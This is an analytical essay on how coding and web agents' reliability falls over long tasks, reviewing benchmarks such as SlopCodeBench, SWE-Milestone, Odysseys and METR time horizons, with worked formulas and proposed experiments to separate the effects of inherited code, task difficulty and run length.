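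The third checkpoint requires a bigger change. If a user searches for print($X), where $X stands for any one expression, the tool should find both print(total) and print(max(a, b)). To find reliably where the expression ends, the tool has to parse the file into a tree that shows how the code is nested. The agent can rebuild the tool around such trees or add a second search method beside the old one. Adding a method is quicker, but every later feature may then have to work with both. Orlanski and colleagues show part of a solution from the last checkpoint in which one 117-line function has a branch for each kind of rule.

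The fifth request sounds much like the second, and its difficulty depends largely on what the agent did earlier. The third request would be harder than the first for anyone. Success could therefore fall at late checkpoints because of the agent's earlier work or because the later requests are harder in themselves.

### Three ways to count a success

Some of the hidden tests, the core tests, check behaviour that the description states or shows. Others check error handling and less obvious cases. Regression tests are the tests from all earlier checkpoints, which the program has to keep passing. The benchmark has three solve rates:

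- The core rate is the share of checkpoints at which the program passes all the core tests.
- The isolated rate requires it to pass every new test but ignores the regression tests.
- The strict rate requires it to pass everything.

The strict rate can fall simply because old bugs accumulate. An unrepaired bug from the second checkpoint makes every later checkpoint fail by this measure, even if the agent's later work is perfect. The core rate is a better guide to whether agents get worse, although a new feature may still fail because it relies on old, broken code.

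Across 15 models, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. It was 2.5 times the isolated rate at the first checkpoint and 5.4 times at the last, so the isolated rate fell from about 26% to about 7%. No agent solved every checkpoint of any problem.

The scoring may exaggerate the fall somewhat. When an agent crashed partway through a problem, its remaining checkpoints counted as failures. But the researchers measured code quality at 2,869 checkpoints, only 71 fewer than 15 complete runs would contain. Even if all 71 were final checkpoints lost to crashes, they would explain at most 13 points of the 29-point drop. Late checkpoints may also have more core tests, which would make passing them all harder. The pass rate on the less obvious functionality tests fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%, so the size of the decline depends heavily on which tests are counted.

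The average cost of a checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2 from start to end. This is weaker evidence of a problem, because a larger program takes longer to read even when it is well written.

### Measuring how the code changes

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their main measure, structural erosion, captures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with each condition or loop. Each function f has a mass:

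mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function of 36 lines with a complexity of 12, and four functions of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 72 and the others 12 each, so erosion is 72/120, or 0.60. If the agent adds a feature by putting 13 more lines in the large function and raising its complexity by 4, that function's mass becomes 16 × √49 = 112, and erosion rises to 0.70. If it instead writes a separate function of 16 lines with a complexity of 4, erosion falls to 0.53.

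Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%, where a run is one agent's work on one problem. In a problem called forge, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which had a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

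Human projects can deteriorate too, so the researchers took up to 30 commits (saved changes) from the history of each of 473 open-source Python projects:

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Erosion added per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.026 | 0.005 |
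| Verbosity added per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Verbosity rose in human projects nearly as often as in agents' programs, but by much less. The rates in the last two rows are hard to compare because a checkpoint adds a large feature to a small, new program, while a commit may change a few lines in a huge one. Having human programmers work through the same 36 problems would give a fairer comparison.

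Code quality and success both decline over a run, but the study's figures give little support to the idea that eroded code causes the later failures. The correlation between erosion and passing the next checkpoint is −0.018, or practically zero, so a program with high erosion is hardly more likely to fail next than one with low erosion. For program length, the correlation is −0.212.

### Cleaner code without better results

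The researchers then tried to prevent the decline with better instructions. The standard prompt only tells the agent to satisfy the description. An "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as huge functions, needless checks and variables used only once. A "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution and then tidy it up.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Core rate | Strict rate |
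|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 60.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 57.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 62.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 62.8% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 61.2% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 63.3% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 66.8% | 14.8% |
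| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 63.3% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 67.3% | 8.2% |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the first checkpoint, but quality then generally declined at about the same pace as without them. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt had better code at the end than at the start.

When GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, the number of checkpoints it solved under the strict rate also fell, from 29 to 18. The number should have risen if tangled code were the main reason for late failures. The table shows only one run for each combination, so some of the difference may be chance. The anti-slop prompt also discourages defensive checks, which may have made the agent fail some error-handling tests. Still, it seems that either code structure matters less to these agents than one would expect, or erosion measures the wrong part of it.

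### Little progress since GPT-5.5

Newer models have barely improved on these scores. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, as it stood in November 2026, includes these results:

| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 67.9% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
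| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 |

GPT-6 Astra's strict rate corresponds to 32 solved checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5 solved. The leaderboard doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

More reasoning had much the same effect as better prompts. At extra-high effort, Opus 5.5 wrote less eroded code (0.50) than at medium effort, but its core rate was slightly lower (71.9%) and it cost about four times as much.

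These are averages over all checkpoints, so they can't show whether newer models decline less towards the end. Late decline also explains only part of the low strict rates, because the 15 models in the paper passed all the new tests at only about a quarter of first checkpoints, when they had no old code to deal with. Agents have to infer many edge cases from the description, and they fail the checkpoint if they guess even one wrong.

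### The same tasks, separately and in sequence

SlopCodeBench never tests an agent on a late checkpoint starting from good code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, includes such a test for existing projects. It divides stretches of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 tasks, or milestones, many of which depend on earlier ones. In the separate condition, the agent starts each milestone from the project's real code at that point. In the chained condition, it starts from whatever it has built so far.

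Leading models scored over 80% on separate milestones, but the best score on chained milestones was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% on separate milestones to 21.1% on chained ones. The milestones are the same in both conditions, so the difficulty of the late requests can't explain the gap.

The score combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision is roughly the share of changed test results that are improvements:

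precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An average milestone has about 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that should keep passing. An agent might fix all 17 but break 100 of the others, which is less than 2% of them. Its recall would be 100% and its precision 18/118, or 15%, giving a score of 26%. A chained score of 38% therefore doesn't mean that most of the program has stopped working.

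Recall also kept rising at a nearly steady rate as agents added new features, while precision levelled off. Failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the problems, and some bugs stopped later tests from running. This looks more like accumulating errors than a loss of skill, since the agents could still do the next task but didn't fix what they had broken in previous ones.

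The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of inherited code, because chained agents also kept one continuous conversation, which software summarised when it grew too long. The hidden tests also come from the real project, so an agent's earlier design might be sound but incompatible with a later test written for the original design. SlopCodeBench mostly avoids this problem by testing only what a user could observe.

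The 80% figure also partly reflects how Deng and colleagues built the benchmark. Reviewers had a strong agent attempt the separate milestones and added missing details to the instructions until leading models typically scored 80 to 90%. The chained agents received the same instructions, so the gap still needs explaining, but the instructions may suit the original code better than an agent's version of it.

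### Easy requests first, and one very large request

In *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents work towards a later version of a real project for up to 20 rounds. In each round, an architect agent reads the failing tests and describes up to five urgent requirements, and a programmer agent changes the code. The original benchmark has 100 tasks, with an average of 71 commits between the starting and target versions. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a release with 226 tasks.

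The main measure, EvoScore, is a weighted average of progress after each round:

EvoScore = Σ γ^i × a_i / Σ γ^i

Here a_i is the progress after round i. It ranges from −1, if the agent has broken every test that passed at the start, to 1, if it has reached the target. When γ is above 1, later rounds count for more.

Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed. Only two models, both Claude Opus, got through more than half. Twelve of the 20 models broke tests more often in later rounds, but this is weak evidence of a trend, since 20 coin tosses would come up heads at least 12 times about a quarter of the time.

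Most of the progress came in the first four rounds. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents meet the easy requirements first and leave the hard ones for later. This order would be one reason the late rounds are harder, and progress per round would decline even if every round began with excellent code.

*SWE-EVO* (2025) tests agents on long projects by making each task bigger. In each task, an agent has to make the changes that turned one release of a project into the next, without breaking an average of 793 existing tests. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), the changes span 21 files on average, and GPT-5 with the OpenHands agent framework solved 21% of these tasks, compared with 65% of SWE-bench Verified.

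The agent starts each of these tasks from human code, so its own earlier programs can't explain the lower score. The size of the request may be enough to explain it, and the agent may have scored higher on Verified because it remembered the public fixes. A chain of milestones is also a lot of work in total, but the agent receives it in pieces that it can usually complete separately.

### One request, two authors

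The most direct test of inherited code comes from Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They started from existing benchmark tasks, including those in SWE-bench Verified, and added a step before each one:

1. They emptied the functions that the task would later require changing, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. An agent wrote those functions again. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the project's existing tests without already solving the later task.
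3. The agent then attempted the original task twice, once with its own version of the functions and once with the human version.

The request, the agent and the final tests are the same in both attempts, and both versions of the code pass the existing tests. Only the author of the functions differs. The change in success rate when agents built on agent code, in percentage points, was:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | FeatBench |
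|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.1 | −3.1 | −7.7 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5 | −1.0 | +3.1 | +0.8 | −12.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −13.1 | −6.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −6.1 | −3.1 | −6.9 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The FeatBench results cover only 16 tasks, so a change of 6.2 points there represents one task. Overall, the two attempts had different outcomes in 454 cases, and the agent succeeded with the human code in 64.3% of them. Inherited code therefore seems to matter, even after a single step.

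The complexity and length of the rewritten functions didn't predict which version would do better, which fits the weak link between erosion and success in SlopCodeBench. Differences in how the functions checked inputs and handled errors were better predictors. For example, an agent's function might return a default value where the human one reported an error. The existing tests didn't detect this difference, but a later change could depend on it. The odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high when the agent's version had a difference of this kind, but all the measured features together explained little of the variation.

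The models may also have memorized parts of the human version, which is the published code of well-known projects, whereas the agent's version is new. Patel and colleagues don't separate this advantage from code quality, so some of the drop could come from the agent's code being unfamiliar rather than worse. Renaming everything in both versions, as in the disguised repositories of the previous section, would help separate the two effects. If the gap disappeared, the agents had probably benefited from memorized human code.

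### Changing the code midway

Because SlopCodeBench uses fresh conversations, a growing record of earlier messages can't explain the decline. Length and earlier mistakes could still contribute, since a larger program fills more of the context when the agent reads it, and the agent's old mistakes come back into the context with the code. In forge, Opus 4.7 repeated the same pair of branches for option after option, which may be self-conditioning or just a programmer's habit of matching the surrounding code.

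In a fresh conversation, the agent also loses its record of why it chose a design and which weaknesses it had noticed. This loss could matter, since keeping a model's earlier reasoning helped so much in ARC-AGI-3. Running SlopCodeBench with and without a short set of design notes would show how much the loss matters.

To separate the remaining causes, an experimenter could stop each run before a late checkpoint and replace the code. The request and the tests would stay the same, and each new attempt would begin without any history:

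| Starting code | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The agent's own program | The ordinary benchmark |
| The same program with its bugs repaired but its structure unchanged | Inherited bugs |
| A clean program by an experienced programmer | Inherited bugs and poor structure together |
| The clean program with unusual names and an unusual but sound organisation | Unfamiliar structure |

If agents given the clean program at the last checkpoint did as well as they do at the first, inherited code would explain the decline. If they still fell to about 35% on the core tests, the late requests would be harder in themselves. If repairing only the bugs improved their scores, that would suggest old mistakes contributed to the decline, and any further gain from the clean program would suggest that the code's structure did too. If agents did worse with the unusual version than with the ordinary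 clean one, unfamiliarity would be a likely cause, provided that experienced programmers found both equally easy to extend.

SlopCodeBench suits this experiment because its tests would accept any program that behaves correctly. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately avoid replacing the agent's code because that would break the link between the agent's early decisions and its later results. Keeping the link makes sense for measuring the whole process, but a test of the cause has to break it.

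Some benchmarks already give the agent clean code at every step. SWE-Chain-Evo, part of *EvoArena* (2026), replaces the agent's code with the reference version after each milestone. A second version could run the same milestones but carry the agent's own code forward. If both versions started a new conversation at each milestone, comparing them would measure the effect of inherited code over a long sequence, without the continuous conversation history that complicates SWE-Milestone.

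## Whether tests of early or short stretches overstate reliability

Long tests are expensive, and developers repeat them whenever they change an agent. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running one leading model once through SWE-bench Verified at $715 to $935.

Testers can save money by choosing short tasks, by stopping runs of longer tasks before the end, or by placing the system at each step of a correct run of a longer task and scoring only its next action. Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark that uses saved web pages, works in the last way. Each method leaves out a different part of what happens when an agent works through a long task by itself.

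### A 7% success rate that looks like 74%

Suppose a task has 30 steps, and one mistake is enough to fail it. The first five steps are familiar to the agent, which gets each of them right 99% of the time. It gets each of the other 25 right 90% of the time.

If an agent gets each of the first five steps of a 30-step task right 99% of the time, and each later step right 90% of the time, it will pass a test of the first five steps 0.99^5, or 95%, of the time. A tester who assumes that the agent stays this accurate will expect it to complete the whole task 0.99^30, or 74%, of the time. It will actually complete the task 0.99^5 × 0.90^25, or about 7%, of the time. More five-step tests would make the tester more certain of the 99% figure but wouldn't reveal the later drop in accuracy.

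Scoring single steps along a correct run reveals the problem only if that run includes the unfamiliar states. If every run passes through them, the test finds an average step accuracy of 91.5%, and 0.915^30 is again about 7%. But if they come from the agent's own choices, as when a coding agent organises a program in an odd but workable way, the correct run never contains them. The test could then report 99% at every step and suggest 74% again. The correct run also leaves out the agent's own earlier mistakes, which made later mistakes more likely in Sinha and colleagues' running sums. The method can also underestimate reliability, because it may mark a good action as wrong if it differs from the recorded one.

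If the tester stops every run after step 15, about 33% of runs will have no mistakes, but only a fifth of those would have gone on to succeed. Counting the clean runs as successes gives a success rate of 33%, and counting all unfinished runs as failures gives 0%. So stopping early can make an agent look better or worse than it is, depending on how the tester scores unfinished runs.

### From perfect at four steps to 13% at sixteen

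Mittal measured how success falls with length in nine models, most of them now old, on four artificial tasks. In three of the tasks, the model has to keep account balances, follow a variable through a series of changes, or apply edits to a short piece of text. The fourth is closer to an agent's work. The model has to follow a hidden chain for a set number of hops, and it learns where each hop leads only by inspecting the current node, so it can't plan the route in advance. Results on that task for five of the models were:

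| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

A four-step test would have given Qwen2.5-72B a perfect score. Every rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per cell, so the numbers are rough. Chance may explain why Qwen2.5-7B seems to improve between four steps and 16. Two of the nine models did badly even at two steps, although Mittal mentions only one in the text.

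Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. If it solves 87% of eight-step chains, it should solve about 75% (0.87 × 0.87) of 16-step chains. Every step is of the same kind, so neither harder steps nor unfamiliar situations are an obvious explanation. One possible contributor is that models sometimes wrote something the software couldn't read as a valid action, which happened in 21% of runs across the study and more often in longer ones.

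Mittal also reports that step accuracy in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rate rises. That doesn't follow if the average includes steps after the first mistake. In the text-editing task, one wrong edit makes every later version of the text wrong. If a model has a constant hazard rate, say a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, and can't recover, it will be right about 90% of the time at step 5 and 60% at step 25. To measure the hazard rate at a given step, one would have to count only the runs that were still correct before it.

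The study's comparison of step count with context length is more informative. Mittal gave models the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, and all in a single message. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and 0.67 with the single message, although success with the single message was lower from the start. The decline was steeper with the shortened history, where the factor was 0.50. The number of operations therefore seems to have mattered more than the length of the text or whether the operations were spread over several turns, unless the shortened history lacked something the models needed.

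### An average that doesn't fit its own formula

Mittal then uses these results to estimate success on tasks as long as those in well-known benchmarks. The stated method is to raise the average step reliability, 0.61, to the power of the number of steps. Mittal reports estimates of 0.42 for eight steps and 0.24 for 100 steps, but the formula gives about 0.02 for eight steps and practically zero for 100.

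Averaging in a different order could explain the gap. Suppose that a quarter of the combinations of model and task have a step reliability of 0.9995, a quarter have 0.95 and half have 0.24. The average is 0.61. If one calculates the success rate for each combination first and averages afterwards, the results are:

| Steps | Reported estimate | 0.61 to that power | Average over the invented mix |
|---|---|---|---|
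| 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.0006 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.00005 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.30 | practically 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.24 | practically 0 | 0.24 |

This mix is invented, but it reproduces the reported estimates to within a percentage point, so Mittal probably averaged over very unequal combinations. In the mix, a quarter of the combinations nearly always complete a 100-step task and the rest nearly always fail. If Mittal's combinations were similarly unequal, the 0.24 doesn't mean that a typical agent completes such a task a quarter of the time.

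### When a step limit hides success

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long web tasks, many built from people's real browsing histories. In one, the agent must find ten knee surgeons in New York, check each one's profile page and list them in a spreadsheet. A run succeeds only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages about six items.

The researchers first capped every run at 100 steps. Under that limit, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 97.8% of easy tasks, 71.7% of medium ones and 11.0% of hard ones, or 44.5% overall. A test with only easy tasks would have made the model look much better. But 39% of its runs reached the limit, so the low score on hard tasks didn't show that it couldn't do them with more steps.

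With a limit of 200 steps, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 76.5% of all tasks. On a set of 76 hard tasks, its success rate rose from about 10% to 64.5%, so most of its apparent weakness there had come from running out of steps. Even at 200 steps, 14.5% of runs reached the limit. Jang and colleagues calculate that if all of these had succeeded, the overall rate would have been 86%, so at least 14% of tasks failed for some other reason.

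Extra steps didn't help every model. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, completed one of the same 76 tasks by step 100 and no more by step 200. A low score under a step limit can therefore mean that an agent is either slow or incapable, and testers may have to raise the limit to find out which. A step limit can also distort comparisons between models. Opus 4.6 took one action per step and GPT-5.4 took about two, so 100 steps allowed GPT-5.4 roughly twice as many actions.

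Some of Opus 4.6's remaining failures happened at the end of the task. In one run, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices and looking up baseball games but never wrote the required travel summary. A test of its browsing alone would have missed that failure.

The system earned nearly the same average number of checklist points per step under both limits, which the researchers take as a sign that its work didn't get worse after step 100. This evidence is weak because short runs contribute most to the average, and those runs ended before step 100 under either limit.

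### Predicting the result of an unfinished run

Shi and colleagues also stop runs early, but they predict the outcome instead of counting an unfinished run as a failure. They train two small classifiers on complete runs by other agents, one to recognise runs that will succeed and the other runs that will fail. After each step of a new run, the classifiers estimate the probabilities of success and failure from signs such as error messages, test results and repeated actions. If either probability passes a chosen threshold, the run stops and the prediction is recorded as the result.

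In one example, a 45-step coding run, the agent had reproduced the bug by step 20, changed the one faulty line at step 23, and spent the rest of the run testing. Someone who knew the correct fix could have stopped the run at step 23 and recorded the same result.

With a 95% threshold, the method stopped about 35% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, and its prediction was right for 95% of those. It saved 26% of all steps and changed each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. On TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, and Toolathlon, which tests the use of many software tools, it saved 13 to 25% of steps and changed scores by about two points or less.

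On SWE-bench Verified, the classifiers' confidence was too low to stop about 65% of the runs, so these results don't mean that the early part of a run usually reveals its outcome. With a threshold of 75%, the method saved 63% of steps, but the average error in an agent's score rose to 4.1 points.

Promising starts also predicted success less reliably than bad starts predicted failure. In one TerminalBench test, the classifiers had not been trained on any runs that used the same software around the model. At a confidence threshold of 85%, their predictions of failure were right 92% of the time, and their predictions of success only 69%. On Toolathlon, they made no predictions of success at a threshold of 90%. This is partly because failure is easier to predict where most runs fail. But on SWE-bench Verified, predictions of success were right 94% of the time at the 95% threshold, almost as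 often as predictions of failure.

The classifiers are trained on how other agents' runs ended, so using them doesn't require assuming that early accuracy will last. But a new agent may start like the others and finish differently. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) looked for such cases in almost 5,000 SWE-bench Verified runs by ten models. For each model, Cao trained the classifiers on runs by the other nine, without giving them the correct fixes. The classifiers stopped 2,822 runs. About 95% of their predictions of success and 85% of their predictions of failure were right.

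The classifiers were overconfident about GPT-5 mini. They predicted success in 235 of its runs with about 97% confidence, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. Adjusting for the model's overall success rate reduced the gap from 19 points to 14. The classifiers were also about 11 points too confident when they predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6, though that figure comes from only 41 runs.

Cao found no general failure to transfer to new agents. The same classifiers' errors on two new models typically differed by only two to four points. Neither of the two large errors was confirmed on TerminalBench, where the classifiers never predicted success for GPT-5 mini.

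The error seen with GPT-5 mini could arise because the agent starts well and then makes a poor final fix, or because its habits resemble those of stronger models throughout a run. Cao's audit doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Horizons longer than most of the test

METR's time horizons come from tasks of many lengths. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, which uses the time a human expert needs as the length of a task. For each agent, METR fits a curve that can be written as

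P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Horizons have grown so quickly that METR has struggled to measure them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few very long tasks and the model could do nearly everything else. METR (2026) had enlarged its task set that January, but the new set still had relatively few tasks that the latest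 models couldn't do. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

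When a model solves nearly every task in a test, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. As with the five-step test, the estimate for long tasks then comes largely from shorter ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. It therefore increased much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in time. Someone who tested only tasks of 2 to 30 minutes might conclude that length hardly matters.

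A horizon at 50% success is also a poor guide to high reliability. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete one-hour tasks 94% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. If the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer, as Ord later concluded, the 99% horizon would be even shorter. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

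METR's results for GPT-5 make the constant-hazard model hard to accept as a description of individual tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task of this length, it would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of them. It did so on about two thirds, so most of the uncertainty about whether it would succeed came from which task it faced. Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern on SWE-rebench, with mixed results on only six of 57 tasks.

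### How pooling can create a decline or hide one

When success depends heavily on the task, combining steps from different tasks can misrepresent what happens within each run. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy and take ten steps, with 98% accuracy at each step, while the other half are hard and take 40 steps, with 88% accuracy at each step. If every run continues to its last step, average accuracy is 93% over the first ten steps and 88% from step 11 onward, when only the hard tasks are still running. The average falls even though accuracy stays constant within every task.

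If each run ends at its first mistake, the hard runs drop out early. Average accuracy among the remaining runs can then rise, as in the first section's example of mixed easy and hard tasks, and hide a real decline.

Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones in some tasks but not in others, so one can't assume which effect will dominate. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied simulated customer service by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. A randomly chosen failed run had a longer transcript than a randomly chosen successful one 74% of the time in the airline tasks, but only 46% of the time in the retail tasks.

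Human baselines can also leave out failed attempts. METR usually bases a task's length on how long it took the people who completed it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed human attempts barely changes how fast the models' horizons grow but raises the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, so leaving out the failures makes the models look less capable.

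Replaying runs avoids some of these problems by comparing different points within the same task. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) used recorded runs in which an agent looked for the files behind a software bug. They restarted the agent from 190 points in 38 tasks, eight times from each point, and measured how much the results varied. After they adjusted for the average result at each point, the task explained 64% of the remaining variation, compared with about 20% expected by chance, while the step number explained almost none.

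This is evidence against a general increase in uncertainty as a run goes on. It doesn't rule out a decline in average success, and it covers only the search for the right files. The larger models in the SWE-bench studies usually found those files and failed when they had to write the fix.

### Where the decisive mistake falls

Another approach is to look at where failed runs went wrong. If agents get worse over time, decisive mistakes should be more common near the end. But many failed runs have no decisive mistake.

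Naagarajan and Streif mostly used τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers by changing a database. They defined a decisive mistake as a change that makes the right final result impossible to reach. After each change the agent made, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce that result from the database as it then stood. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a mistake. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded.

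By convention, the label for those runs marks where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end. In three groups of runs by Llama models, a rule that always picked the last step agreed with the labels 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. The labelling therefore creates a pattern that could be mistaken for evidence that agents go wrong late. The mistakes confirmed by replay mostly fell around the middle of the run, and the last-step rule did little better than chance at finding them.

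The share of failures with a confirmed mistake also varied greatly. It was 36.4% for the same small Llama model on airline tasks but 2.3% on retail tasks, and 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks in a newer version of the benchmark. Any general claim about where agents fail would therefore depend heavily on the agent and the task.

Even a reliable record of when first mistakes happen has to be compared with what a constant error rate would produce. Mittal found that the first error tends to come about a third of the way through a long run, which doesn't necessarily mean that agents are weaker early on. If an agent has a 5% chance of going wrong at each of 30 steps, about half of the runs that contain a mistake will have their first one by step 10.

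When a language model is asked to find the mistake, its answer can also depend on how much of the run it sees. In a study by He and colleagues, a judging model saw either the run up to a given point or the complete run, and seeing the later steps systematically changed which step it blamed. The study's replays didn't establish which step was responsible either, since only 5.3% of the 190 estimated effects of individual steps passed the usual test of significance, about as many as chance would produce.

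### Measurements that would answer the question

To find out whether a short test overstates an agent's reliability, testers need to measure its accuracy by step number and by how familiar the situation is, using runs the agent produced itself. SlopCodeBench's falling solve rates come from agents' own runs but aren't sorted by familiarity. Pleiss and colleagues sorted their chess positions by familiarity but didn't have the models play on from them.

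At a minimum, testers should compare familiar and unfamiliar states, each both early and late in a run, which combines the first section's two tests for unfamiliarity. If accuracy falls by the same amount from early to late in both kinds of state, the cause is more likely to be the length of the run, the agent's earlier mistakes or harder late steps than unfamiliarity. Each task should appear in all four groups, because otherwise the late states may come from harder tasks.

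The disguised repositories of Chen and colleagues could be used to measure how much new names reduce a coding agent's chance of success early and late in a task. An experimenter could let an agent work on a bug, save its progress at an early step and a late one, and make two versions of each saved state, one with the original names and one with new names throughout the code and the agent's record. The experimenter would then restart the agent many times from each of the four versions and compare its success rates. They would also have to check on recent projects, as Chen and colleagues did, that the new names don't make the code harder to understand.

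Scoring the chance of eventual success means the experimenter doesn't have to decide which step caused a failure. If that chance is 80% at step 10 and 50% at step 20, something in between made success less likely, even if no single action was clearly wrong. But a falling chance can also result from one early mistake whose effects appear later, so the experimenter should repeat the restarts from late steps after repairing any mistakes the agent had made.

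He and colleagues used eight restarts per point, which is too few to measure this for a single task. When the true chance is 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with eight restarts and five with 100. Averaging over many tasks would require fewer restarts of each. Running enough restarts may still be feasible for short coding jobs, since He and colleagues replayed about 1,900 continuations in under 13 hours. It would take much longer for tasks that occupy an agent for hours.

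Every restarted run should continue until the agent stops by itself or reaches a limit high enough that few runs hit it. Testers should report separately any runs that reach the limit. In Odysseys, counting such runs as failures would have made Opus 4.6's need for more steps look like a loss of ability.
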